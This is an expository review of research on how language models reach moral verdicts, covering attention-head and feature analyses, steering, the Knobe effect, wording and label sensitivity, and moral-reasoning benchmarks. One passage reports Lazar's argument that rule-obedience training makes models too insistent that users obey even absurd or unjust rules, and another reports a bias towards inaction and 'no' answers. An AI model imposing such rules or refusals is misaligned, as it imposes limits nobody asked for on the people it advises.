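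The same problem occurs in real models. In one model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly different effects on the original moral pairs and the neutral controls. Most of a model's heads are probably not devoted to morality, and the controls also differed from the moral pairs in wording and answer words. When Liga and colleagues compared moral pairs with pairs about other norms in the same wording, the average effects were nearly equal, with a ratio of 1.03 to 1, compared with 2.25 to 1 for the original pairs and controls.

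The researchers measured each head's effect with all the others left in place. These effects may not add up to the effect of changing every head at once, so a share of 40% does not mean that the ten heads produce 40% of the verdict.

### A mechanism for evaluation in general

When the prompt ended in "morally", the ten heads' share on moral pairs divided by their share on pairs about other norms averaged 1.00 across the 14 models (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio averaged 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads' share was slightly smaller on moral pairs. Before running the models on the new pairs, Liga and colleagues had decided to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful specialisation, and both intervals fall within that range.

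The heads are therefore not specialised for moral content. They also do not depend on the word "morally", because without it their share was still four to five times that of ten randomly chosen heads.

Copying a head's output shows that the head can change the model's answer, but not that the answer depends on it. The researchers therefore also replaced the output of the ten heads with its average, which removes any prompt-specific information from it. When the prompt included "morally", this typically reduced the model's preference for the better version of a pair by 23% for moral pairs and 28% for pairs about other norms. Without the word, the reductions were 18% and 21%.

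The researchers then tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark. The scenarios include training an enormous dog to shake hands and smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the scores of acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random sets of ten heads. This is good evidence that the models use these heads, because the researchers who selected the heads did not write or label the scenarios.

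A further test shows that the heads respond to more than norms. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. On the 58 pairs they kept, the heads had the same share as on pairs about norms when "morally" was absent. When it was present, the share was about halfway between the share for norms and the share for things such as harvests. The heads seem to belong to a mechanism for evaluating things as good or bad, which is somewhat more involved when the phrase is about a person.

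Such a mechanism could be part of an internal standard of better and worse, which would be a functional analogue of normativity. However, its breadth is a problem for that interpretation. Losing a raffle is bad for the loser, but it isn't wrong and nobody is accountable for it, so something else in the model would have to distinguish misfortune from wrongdoing. The scoring method would tend to hide this distinction even if the models made it, because it adds the probability of "good" to those of "right" and "justified".

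The heads may also be partly specialised for producing evaluative words. When the researchers labelled the two versions of a pair A and B and asked the models to complete "I choose Option", the models usually chose the better version. Removing the ten heads also weakened this preference, but the effect was larger than that of removing any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 for pairs about other norms. Some models apparently don't rely especially on the heads that help them call an act good when they choose the better act.

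Instruction tuning changed the heads' relative contributions only slightly. Across all heads, the shares in each original model correlated with those in its tuned version at between 0.87 and 0.97. This matters for Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from post-training, because these heads' roles were largely set before post-training began. If the heads carry content about good and bad, then on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory much of that content would have to come from word prediction.

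### Telling morality from etiquette

Liga and colleagues tested whether the models treated moral and non-moral norms alike because they could not tell them apart. They gave each model five example sentences and then a phrase ending in "is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards, such as "ethics", "safety" and "politeness". The most probable standard matched the one human raters had assigned in 81 to 92% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing.

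The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the standard from what the ten selected heads contribute to the hidden state. Without "morally" in the prompt, it was typically right in 83% of cases, but so was a classifier trained on the output of ten random heads. Without that comparison, the first result might have been taken as evidence that the selected heads recognise moral questions. Information about the standard is evidently spread throughout the model, so finding it in a particular component is very weak evidence of what that component does.

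The models do use this information, but only slightly. In eight of the smaller ones, the researchers located a direction in the hidden states associated with words such as "morality" and removed it. In seven of the eight, the preference for the better version of moral pairs fell by 2 to 11%, and the other preferences fell by less or not at all. Removing a few hundred neurons that responded differently to moral pairs had a similar effect in four Llama models, reducing the moral preference by 5 to 9%.

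Moral pairs also differ from the others in topic, which may be what these neurons were responding to. Liga and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs about harm to others with matching pairs about harm to oneself. For example, one pair was about driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and its match was about your own seatbelt. Removing the neurons weakened both preferences by about the same amount, with only a slight difference in two models. The neurons therefore seem to respond to the situation more than to the moral standard.

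The models' answers did sometimes distinguish the two. The researchers tested each of the 14 models with and without the word "morally". In 11 of these 28 tests, the model distinguished the better act from the worse one more strongly when other people were at risk, and in none did it do so less strongly. The components the researchers had identified accounted for hardly any of this difference. They explain part of how the models reach an evaluation, but mostly not why harm to a child counts for more than the same harm to the driver.

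### Features that follow a single word

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct a model's hidden states as combinations of a few patterns from a large learned set. They call these patterns features and hope each will match something people can name, such as cruelty or a legal term.

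Liga and colleagues used 14 sets of features and found between 37 and 222 in each that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts ended in "morally" and the neutral ones did not, so the features might have been responding to that word rather than to moral concepts. To test this, the researchers tried nonsensical prompts such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally". The features were 70 to 99% as active on these prompts as on moral ones. When the researchers removed "morally" from the moral prompts, the features' activity fell to between 1 and 33% of its former level.

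The features mostly respond to which word comes last. Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" hardly activated them, although it makes a prompt just as moral. Labelling them "moral features" would therefore have been wrong, even though they separated moral from neutral prompts very well. A probe for Marta's intentions would be mislabelled in the same way if it had learned to detect the word "deliberately".

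On the original pairs, the sets of features also typically explained only about 4% of the difference between the two versions' hidden states. Failing to find a feature for moral wrongness in such a set is therefore weak evidence that the model has no state that registers it.

### Pushing a verdict in one direction

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a vector to its internal activity while it processes a prompt. In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, Liga and Yu (2025) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using 284 pairs of prompts, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, they subtracted the activity at the last token of one prompt from the activity at the last token of the other, then added a multiple of the difference in ten of the model's layers.

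At the most effective steering strength, the number of permissive answers rose from 253 to 278 out of 284. Most of the shifts were small, and only 57 pairs (20.1%) moved in the expected direction by more than a threshold set with prompts on neutral subjects such as the weather. Steering individual neurons appeared to work much better. When Liga and Yu pushed only the five neurons that differed most between the two prompts, they counted a change of stance in all 284 pairs, and pushing the neurons the other way reversed it.

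The result for neurons is weaker than it sounds. The researchers pushed each neuron in the direction that had worked in an earlier test, and they halved the threshold for success. They also took each direction from the same pair on which they tested it. They acknowledge that choosing the best strength on the same pairs they reported may have inflated the success rate. The study does show that small changes near the end of the computation can shift a moral answer, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses those neurons to reach that answer.

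The controls do not establish what the steering changed. Steering did not alter the model's text on neutral prompts in any of 852 comparisons, so it was not simply disrupting the model. But a vector that made the model more positive about everything would also pass this test, because completing a neutral prompt such as "The capital of France is" involves no evaluation.

The 2026 study by Liga and colleagues suggests that this may be what happened. They computed a direction from half of their pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence, then tested it on other pairs. In all 14 models, it raised the scores for moral phrases, phrases about other norms and phrases about things such as harvests. It raised the scores of both versions of a pair, so mocking the child and comforting her both scored higher.

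### Moral foundations and the match with human judgement

Moral Foundations Theory holds that people's moral concerns fall into several kinds, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these five in 14 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned.

For each foundation they used about 200 one-sentence stories, such as a teenager laughing at someone who is fumbling with groceries. They averaged the model's hidden states over these stories and subtracted the average over stories about breaches of convention. If h is the hidden state at the last token of a story, the direction for care is

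v_care = (average of h over stories about care) − (average of h over stories about convention)

They then took the dot product of this direction, scaled to length 1, with the hidden state of each Reddit post in a set that people had labelled by moral foundation. If the direction matches what the labellers meant by care, posts about care should score higher than non-moral posts.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models encode moral concepts in a way that is "isomorphic to human judgment". An isomorphism is an exact match of structure, and their figures fall far short of that. In a typical model before instruction tuning, a randomly chosen post labelled as being about authority scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post about 61 times in 100. Authority was the foundation that the models separated best. For loyalty, the weakest, the figure is 56, and chance would give 50. Both figures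 come from whichever layer separated the posts best.

The relations between the foundations are a more direct test of structure. The theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. But in 12 of the 14 models fairness was closer to authority than to care, and in 12 sanctity was separate from the other foundations. Loyalty and authority were close together in every model, as the theory predicts. Yu and colleagues point out that these groupings also vary between human cultures, so the mismatch does not show that the models differ from all people. But a claim of isomorphism requires evidence that the models reproduce some measured human pattern, and distinguishing labelled posts from other posts slightly better than chance is not such evidence.

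Their steering experiments give better evidence that the directions affect models' answers. The researchers added each direction while a model rated statements from a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings for that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering at these strengths lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points. The researchers again chose the layer with the largest suitable response, but chance is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern in so many cases.

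The effects also extended to questions about other subjects, though unevenly. Pushing a model from authority towards care changed its ratings on a separate questionnaire about values in the predicted direction in 76% of cases. The theory also predicts that this push will make models describe their politics as more liberal, but only 4 of 14 did. The directions can therefore influence how a model rates general statements about values. The questionnaires did not test whether a model relies on these directions to reach a verdict on a particular act.

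### The Knobe effect

When somebody knowingly brings about a side effect without caring about it, people tend to call it intentional if it is bad and unintentional if it is good. This is called the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who reported it in 2003. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested three models for it with 80 scenarios, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one of the bad ones, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring either way. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally.

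The table shows the average rating for bad side effects minus the average rating for good ones.

| Model | After pretraining only | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study that gave 22 people some of the same scenarios, the gap was 3.15. In the models, the effect was small or absent after pretraining, and fine-tuning, a form of post-training, made it much larger. This held for smaller and larger models, and a fine-tuned Gemma model with 27 billion parameters had a gap of 6.07, almost twice the human one. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on human preferences passes on human biases. Fine-tuning might also have made the models better at following the instruction to give a rating, which could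 reveal an asymmetry that pretraining had already produced.

To find where the effect arises, the researchers ran each scenario through the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model. For each layer separately, they replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state with the pretrained model's and let the remaining fine-tuned layers complete the answer. Replacing the state at the most effective layer almost eliminated the gap, and they conclude that the bias is located in a specific set of layers.

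This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Liga and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time, whereas this procedure replaces the entire hidden state. The later layers then receive only what the pretrained model computed, which removes at once everything that fine-tuning changed in the earlier layers. The pretrained model hardly shows the Knobe effect, so it is unsurprising that replacing the hidden state at some layer removes the effect. Reporting only the layer with the smallest gap also makes a value near zero more likely.

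The results on general benchmarks support this reading. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, the pretrained Mistral model scored 42.6%, the fine-tuned one 55.9%, and the patched one 46.1%, so patching seems to have partly undone the fine-tuning. Raimondi and colleagues describe the intervention as surgical because average performance over four benchmarks barely changed, but for Mistral a gain on another benchmark offset the loss on TruthfulQA. The experiment shows that the effect depends on differences between the hidden states of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, but not which differences matter.

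It is also debatable whether the Knobe effect is an error. If "intentionally" only describes what Bill knew and wanted, ratings should not depend on whether the side effect is good or bad. But if the word's ordinary meaning includes that someone deserves blame for what happened, neither people who use it this way nor models that follow them are making a mistake. Intervening on a model's internals cannot show which view is correct.

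The Knobe effect complicates the proposed test on Marta. It suggests that evaluation can influence a model's output about intentions, and vice versa, so a probe for intent might partly be detecting how bad the outcome was. Researchers could check this with stories in which Marta's knowledge and desires stay the same but the side effect is harmful in some and helpful in others. If the probe's reading changes with the outcome, the probe is not measuring only what she intended.

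### Larger models, longer cases and harder questions

These studies did not include the strongest current models. The largest model that Yu and colleagues examined had 70 billion parameters, and the finding about a general mechanism for evaluation comes from models with at most 14 billion. That finding held across that range of sizes and in three model families, which gives some reason to expect it in other models. But larger models might have components that distinguish wrongdoing from misfortune more sharply.

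The use of short phrases is an even more serious limitation. In many of the pairs that Liga and colleagues used, one word almost settles the answer. "Mocking", for example, sounds bad before the reader learns who is being mocked. A mechanism that registered only whether words sound pleasant or unpleasant would do well on such pairs. It would do much worse on a report about Marta that also described her workload, a misleading label and an earlier quarrel with the patient, because judging that report requires combining several facts, some of which could change the significance of others.

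At least four of the five raters also had to agree on which version in each pair was better. This was sensible for finding out which heads matter, but it excluded the cases where judgement selection is hardest to explain. When a model has to weigh a dying child's needs against those of a pharmacy's other patients, the same heads might determine the answer, or they might support both sides equally and something else might determine it.

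All the intervention studies measure the model's answer at a single point, mostly from next-word probabilities, and Liga and colleagues gave even their instruction-tuned models plain text to complete instead of a user's message. Models that reason before answering may largely settle on a verdict hundreds of words before stating it. To explain such a verdict, researchers would have to intervene during the written reasoning, let the model continue from there many times, and compare how often each verdict follows.

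The proposed test on Marta would trace a mistaken verdict to a misrepresented fact, which none of the five studies did. Liga and colleagues came closest to the kind of explanation this would need, but they say they cannot yet tell exactly what each of the attention heads they studied computes.

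## Whether verdicts respond to intentions and relationships or to wording

Developers of commercial models usually keep the hidden states private, so outside researchers cannot patch or steer these models. They can still change a story and see whether the verdict changes. If a model excuses a lie once the story says the liar was planning a birthday party, her purpose probably affected the verdict. If the verdict also changes when researchers relabel the possible answers, the labels affected it too, although they have no moral significance.

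### The facsimile problem

A correct verdict is poor evidence of how a model reached it. Julia Haas, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), the difficulty arises because nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process producing a moral answer is structured like the reasoning the answer seems to express.

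In an interview with the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service (UAB Reporter, 2026), the philosopher Joshua May, who worked on the *Nature* paper, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is basing those answers on morally relevant considerations. A hospital that wanted help allocating organ transplants would need a model with moral competence, since some of its patients will be unlike any in the model's training text. May doubts that current systems have it but thinks future ones might.

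The distinction between reasoning and reproducing patterns is less sharp than it sounds. A child who learns from examples that hurting someone on purpose is worse than hurting them by accident has also learned a pattern. If a model applies this pattern correctly to unfamiliar stories, its verdicts depend on something morally relevant, whatever one thinks about its mind. It is more worrying if the model has learned only an associated pattern, such as that stories containing the word "accident" usually end in forgiveness.

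Well-known dilemmas can't show whether a model responds to intentions and relationships or to wording, because its training data includes the dilemmas and commentary on them. Haas and colleagues want new questions that will mislead a model that relies on resemblance. One of their own involves artificial insemination and tangled family relationships, which could lead a model to condemn incest where none has taken place.

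Moral multidimensionality makes good tests harder to write, because many considerations bear on a moral judgement, some of them non-moral, and one can change the significance of another. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which people usually disapprove of, but not when the lie is part of a surprise party. The day of the week, by contrast, makes no difference to whether a lie is acceptable. Relationships have no fixed effect either, so a model can't rely on a rule that kinship makes acts more acceptable. Most people would admire a man for giving his brother a kidney but criticise him for giving his brother a job that a stranger deserved.

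Haas and colleagues also discuss pluralism, the variation in moral standards across cultures and areas of life. Nearly everyone agrees that the day of the week is irrelevant to judging a lie, but people disagree about whether a mother may keep quiet about her son's burglary. Even a well-designed question can't settle what a model ought to say about her. They suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global effort.

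### One lie and six variations

Suppose a model reads that Elena told her husband she was working late on Tuesday, but went to a restaurant to meet a former boyfriend. Researchers ask the model whether the lie was wrong or acceptable and record the probability it assigns to "wrong". They then change one thing at a time. All the figures below are invented.

| Change | What the verdict should do | Probability of "wrong" |
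|---|---|---|
| None | | 80% |
| Elena is meeting the manager to plan her husband's surprise party | Become much milder | 15% |
| The same, but the story mentions only a cake with his name on it and a list of his friends | Become much milder | 60% |
| Elena meets the former boyfriend while strangers hold a surprise party at the next table | Stay the same | 45% |
| Elena tells the lie to a colleague instead of her husband | Probably become milder, though people may disagree | 55% |
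| She tells the lie on Monday | Stay the same | 79% |
| The answers have the labels (A) and (B) instead of Case 1 and Case 2 | Stay the same | 64% |

The results for the cake and the strangers' party suggest that the model responds mainly to the phrase "surprise party". The party and Monday versions alone would suggest that it responds to intentions, because the probability fell by 65 points when Elena's purpose changed and by 1 point when the day changed. The new labels move the verdict by 16 points, so researchers should be cautious about the 25-point drop for the colleague until they have repeated that comparison with other labels.

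All the morally relevant changes in this set excuse Elena. A model that became more lenient whenever a story grew longer could pass such a test, so researchers also need changes that make the lie worse. One version could add that her husband had asked her that morning whether she was seeing anyone.

### Strangers, families and suffering

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for the sake of something else. In one, a criminal gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer wrote up to three variations of each dilemma and also tested 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas.

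| Variation | Example of the added or changed words | Dilemmas with this variation | Average shift towards rule-breaking among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | "to prevent greater loss of life" | 269 | 8.3 points |
| Suffering | "terrified screams" | 138 | 10.5 points |
| Relationship | "your family" instead of "hostages" | 178 | 12.2 points |

Sauter and Schirmer put each version to each model 60 times, using three ways of asking the question and both orders of the options, with ten repetitions of each combination. In a hypothetical case, if a model chose to kill the leader in 20 of the 60 runs about hostages and in 26 of the 60 runs about "your family", the shift would be 43.3% − 33.3%, or 10 percentage points. Most of the average shifts that Sauter and Schirmer found were between 5 and 15 points. Nearly all were towards breaking the rule.

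In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule. The stricter models were no less sensitive to the variations, so a model that started at 20% would typically move about as much as one that started at 40%. Newer open-weight models were more sensitive than older ones, but newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were less sensitive than their predecessors.

The results for relationships support the view that the models have a functional analogue of social context. Whether the people in danger are strangers or relatives is a fact about the situation, and many people think it affects what someone may do to save them. The shift probably did not come from the way the question was asked or the order of the options, since the results were averaged over both.

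The other two variations mostly change emphasis. In the original story, killing the leader is already the only way to save the hostages, so "to prevent greater loss of life" mostly repeats this. Screams make the hostages' fear more vivid but don't change how many hostages there are. Sauter and Schirmer chose these variations because they shift people's judgements, but that doesn't show that judgements ought to shift. A model that responds to them may be responding to presentation.

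Averaged over all the models, verdicts shifted most with consequences and least with relationships, the reverse of the order among people. The models thus responded least to the variation that gives the clearest evidence of sensitivity to social facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the exceptions, responding more to suffering and relationships than to consequences.

The study also included no irrelevant changes for comparison, as Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge. Every variation gave the model a further reason to break the rule or drew attention to an existing reason. A version in which the hostages wore blue coats would have shown how much the models' answers changed when nothing important did. A version in which the gang's leader was "your brother" would have tested whether kinship can also count against killing.

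None of the variations changed what the person intended, so the study leaves open whether verdicts follow intentions. The experiments on the Knobe effect kept the person's attitude the same and changed the outcome. A direct test would have to keep the outcome the same and change the intention, for example by comparing someone who kills the leader to free the hostages with someone who kills him to take over the gang and frees them only as a side effect.

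### Matching people's changes of mind

A model that agreed more often with people's verdicts did not necessarily match their changes of mind better. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey respondents on 65% of the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes, an older model based on Mistral, agreed on only 35%. But when the story described suffering, OpenHermes's pattern of which dilemmas it reconsidered was closer to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.61 against 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

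These correlations are imprecise. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Sauter and Schirmer report 18 correlations, covering the three variations for the best-matching model from each of six developers. Only three exceed 0.45, and none of them concerns relationships. On average, the models respond to family ties in the same direction as people do, but there is little evidence that they respond in the same cases.

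Sauter and Schirmer also steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They subtracted its hidden state for each original dilemma from its hidden state for the variation, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the model had become more willing to break the rule. Adding the resulting vector increased the shifts, and subtracting it reduced or reversed them. The steering lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks by between 1 and 3 points.

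They interpret the vector as a direction for sensitivity to context. But because of how they weighted the differences, it may partly be a direction for choosing the rule-breaking option. Adding such a vector would raise the probability of rule-breaking even if the hostages' identity had no effect on the model's choice. Researchers could test this by adding the vector to dilemmas where the family relationship is a reason to keep the rule.

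### What is right and what people do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) concerns people who witness a crime by someone they may know. In a typical prompt, someone sees a person breaking into a house to steal valuables, and the burglar is the witness's best friend. The model then answers one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?"

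The crimes were assault, burglary and fraud, each at four levels of severity. The mildest assault was a shove in a hallway, and the worst put the victim in hospital with broken bones. The criminal could be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. With several wordings of each combination, there were 1,296 prompts. The researchers ran each prompt three times on each of six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1.

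On average, the models said that reporting the crime was right and that they would report it themselves, each in more than 90% of cases, but they predicted that people would report it in only about half. These predictions depended heavily on the relationship. For instance, o3-mini said it was right to report a best friend for burglary but predicted that people would not, because they would feel torn between the law and their loyalty.

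A person can consistently think that reporting a burglar is right, expect most people to protect their friends, and intend to report the burglar anyway, although the study describes this pattern as an inconsistency. Many people who disapprove of tax evasion would say something similar about taxes. The model's answer about itself is also hard to interpret, since it has no best friend. It may treat "Do you report it?" as a request for advice, which would explain why its answer matches its judgement of what is right.

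The results show that the models have information about how relationships affect what people do, but that this information influences their verdicts much less than their predictions. This supports a functional analogue of the part of social understanding that people use to anticipate what others will do. It is also some evidence against an analogue of the part they use to decide what a friend or relative owes.

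How much it counts depends partly on the pluralism that Haas and colleagues describe. Someone who thinks the law should treat every offender alike will see no fault in a model whose verdict is to report a burglar whoever he is. But according to the study, other traditions, including many in East and South Asia, recognise duties that depend on a person's relationships and position, so a model that gives loyalty little weight is culturally selective. Relationships can also make little difference when the crime is serious, because nearly everyone thinks a witness should report a violent assault. Even so, in all six models the proportion of reports tended to fall as the relationship became closer, whichever question the researchers asked.

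The researchers tried to check the predictions against human answers for 80 of the prompts. The rankings matched well, with a correlation above 0.90, but the predictions differed from the human answers by about 23 percentage points on average. However, the four annotators said whether each crime *should* be reported, not whether people report it. The researchers concede that they can't establish how accurately the models predict real behaviour.

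Its analysis of the models' explanations also calls for caution. The researchers counted words associated with care, fairness, loyalty and authority, and found more loyalty words when models predicted what people would do. Each explanation contained only about five such words. The researchers also counted "right" as a fairness word, although it already appears in the question "Is it right to report it?", so some of the models' apparent concern for fairness may just be repetition of the question's wording.

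Post-training may explain part of the gap between predictions and verdicts. The study compared versions of OLMo, a family of open models, and found that the gap varied with the kind of post-training and the size of the model. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a related effect. He argues that training models to obey rules makes them too insistent that their users obey rules as well, even absurd or unjust ones. If so, the models may recommend reporting partly because the rules require it, with little regard to who is involved.

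### Labels, keywords and the pull of "no"

The clearest evidence that verdicts depend on more than the moral features of a case comes from changes that carry no moral information. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral preferences do not hold up, because the way researchers presented the options distorted the results.

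In an invented example, a model recommends reporting a stranger 90% of the time when "report" is option (A) and 30% of the time when it is option (B), an average of 60%. When the witness's brother replaces the stranger, the figures fall to 80% and 20%, an average of 50%. Averaging over both orders correctly shows that the relationship lowers the probability of recommending a report by 10 points, but it hides the 60-point effect of option order in both cases.

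This is why the March 2026 results can be sound even if Oh and Demberg are right that individual answers are fragile. Sauter and Schirmer measured how a relationship changes a model's average preference. A user who asks a question once, in one form, gets an answer that may depend much more on that form.

The effect extends beyond labels. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question when asked to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose the moral of a fable and found that the best ones contradicted their own answers in roughly 20% of cases, depending on how the choice was framed. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but models trained to reason before answering did not close the gap. Identifying a fable's moral differs from judging an act,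 but both require seeing which parts of a story matter.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The models preferred doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. Most of the models, unlike the people in the study, also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might say "no" when a woman asks whether she should leave her job to care for her father, and "no" again when she asks whether she should stay. By comparing models with and without fine-tuning, Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the training that turns models into chatbots.

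The word "must" is a less clear-cut case. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that models judged more than 90% of everyday scenarios to involve an obligation when the text contained expressions such as "must" or "ought to", including scenarios that people did not regard as obligatory. This differs from sensitivity to labels because "must" carries some information about the situation. Writers often use it to report an obligation, although "You must try the soup" creates none. The models give the word too much weight relative to the rest of the sentence.

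Irrelevant details can still sway newer models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports a 2026 finding by Shaw and colleagues that incidental emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear. Reasoning before answering may not help much, since it made only a marginal difference to the shifts that Sauter and Schirmer measured. But they ran most of their tests without it, and developers have since replaced many of the models in all these studies. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how strongly a label or a stray "must" affects the best models at the end of 2026.

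These results count against the idea that a functional analogue of social understanding alone determines a model's verdict, but they don't show that models lack one. A model may represent the fact that the burglar is the witness's brother, and this may affect its verdict, even if the model is also biased towards whichever option comes first.

### Whether models reason better than their verdicts suggest

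Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, recommend assessing whether a model's moral reasoning is reasonable and consistent, instead of counting how often its verdict matches an approved one. This is an advantage where reasonable people disagree, because two models could reach opposite conclusions about the mother and her son's burglary and both deserve a good mark.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested five parts of moral competence: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them with moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when important information is missing. On the short stories researchers typically use, models generally did better than people without philosophical training. But when Kilov and colleagues wrote new stories that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models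 did worse than people.

This reversal is what one would expect if models rely partly on typical test stories to isolate the details that matter. Such a story might consist only of a lie, a husband and a former boyfriend. In a real account of Elena's evening, the former boyfriend might not appear until the fourth paragraph, after details about the traffic, the menu and parking. Anyone who asks a model for its opinion has to decide what to include, and may leave out the detail that would have changed that opinion.

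Zhu and Lazar reach a more optimistic conclusion by reanalysing MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers had written a list of 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should include. Earlier researchers had asked models for an ordinary answer and checked how many of these points it contained. Zhu and Lazar objected that this gave the models a different task from the philosophers, and asked models to write lists of points too. The table gives the percentage of the philosophers' points that each model covered in 100 dilemmas, with points weighted by importance.

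| Model | Points covered in a list | Points covered in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models also listed considerations that the philosophers had missed. In 100 dilemmas chosen because the philosophers' lists had the most distinctive content, 11 models added 5,748 considerations that the philosophers' lists lacked and omitted 2,542 that they contained, or about five additions and two omissions per model for each dilemma. Of the philosophers' considerations, 44% broke the benchmark's own rule that they should be general enough to apply to different good answers. Rewriting these raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

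This is good evidence that the earlier scores understated what models know about moral considerations, but weaker evidence that they reason well. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the philosophers' points in its lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but far fewer in its ordinary answers. If the lists measured moral reasoning, Mistral would be the better reasoner, which is hard to believe. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing which considerations are relevant from organising them into a sound answer.

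The count of additions and omissions may also be biased, because GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique to which list. Its own lists came out best, with 4.4 additions for every omission, compared with 2.9 for the next best model. GPT-5.4 may have written the richest lists, or it may have been more likely to count points like its own as valuable. A panel of philosophers who didn't know where each point came from could help settle this.

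Lists also raise the facsimile problem most acutely, because writing about medical dilemmas mentions consent, harm and the family's wishes so often that a model could list all three without using any of them to reach a verdict. Kilov and colleagues' buried details are a better test of whether a model can find what matters, and paired stories are a better test of whether it uses what it finds. A natural next step would be to combine the methods by checking whether a model that lists Elena's purpose as relevant changes its verdict when her purpose changes. Another approach, which *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* suggests, is to challenge particular steps of the model's argument and see whether they hold up.

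Lazar is an author of all three of these papers, so the less favourable results and the defence against them come partly from the same laboratory, MINT. The laboratory's overview, *Language Model Moral Competence*, observes that benchmarks reach different conclusions because they define moral competence differently. In the July assessment, Lazar judges today's systems to be "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human" and recommends testing the best models with reasoning switched on. But Lazar also distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says the laboratory has mostly studied the ability. A model could therefore reason about morality as well as Lazar says and still be influenced by the order of the options when it chooses.

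### People are sensitive to wording too

In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described in terms of the 400 who would die, only 22% preferred it. Philosophical training does not seem to protect people from such effects. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas influenced their judgements.

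The people in Sauter and Schirmer's survey also became more willing to break a rule when the story stated consequences they could have worked out themselves. We don't conclude from such findings that people don't understand death, kinship or promises, so sensitivity to presentation is not enough to show that a model lacks a functional analogue of social understanding.

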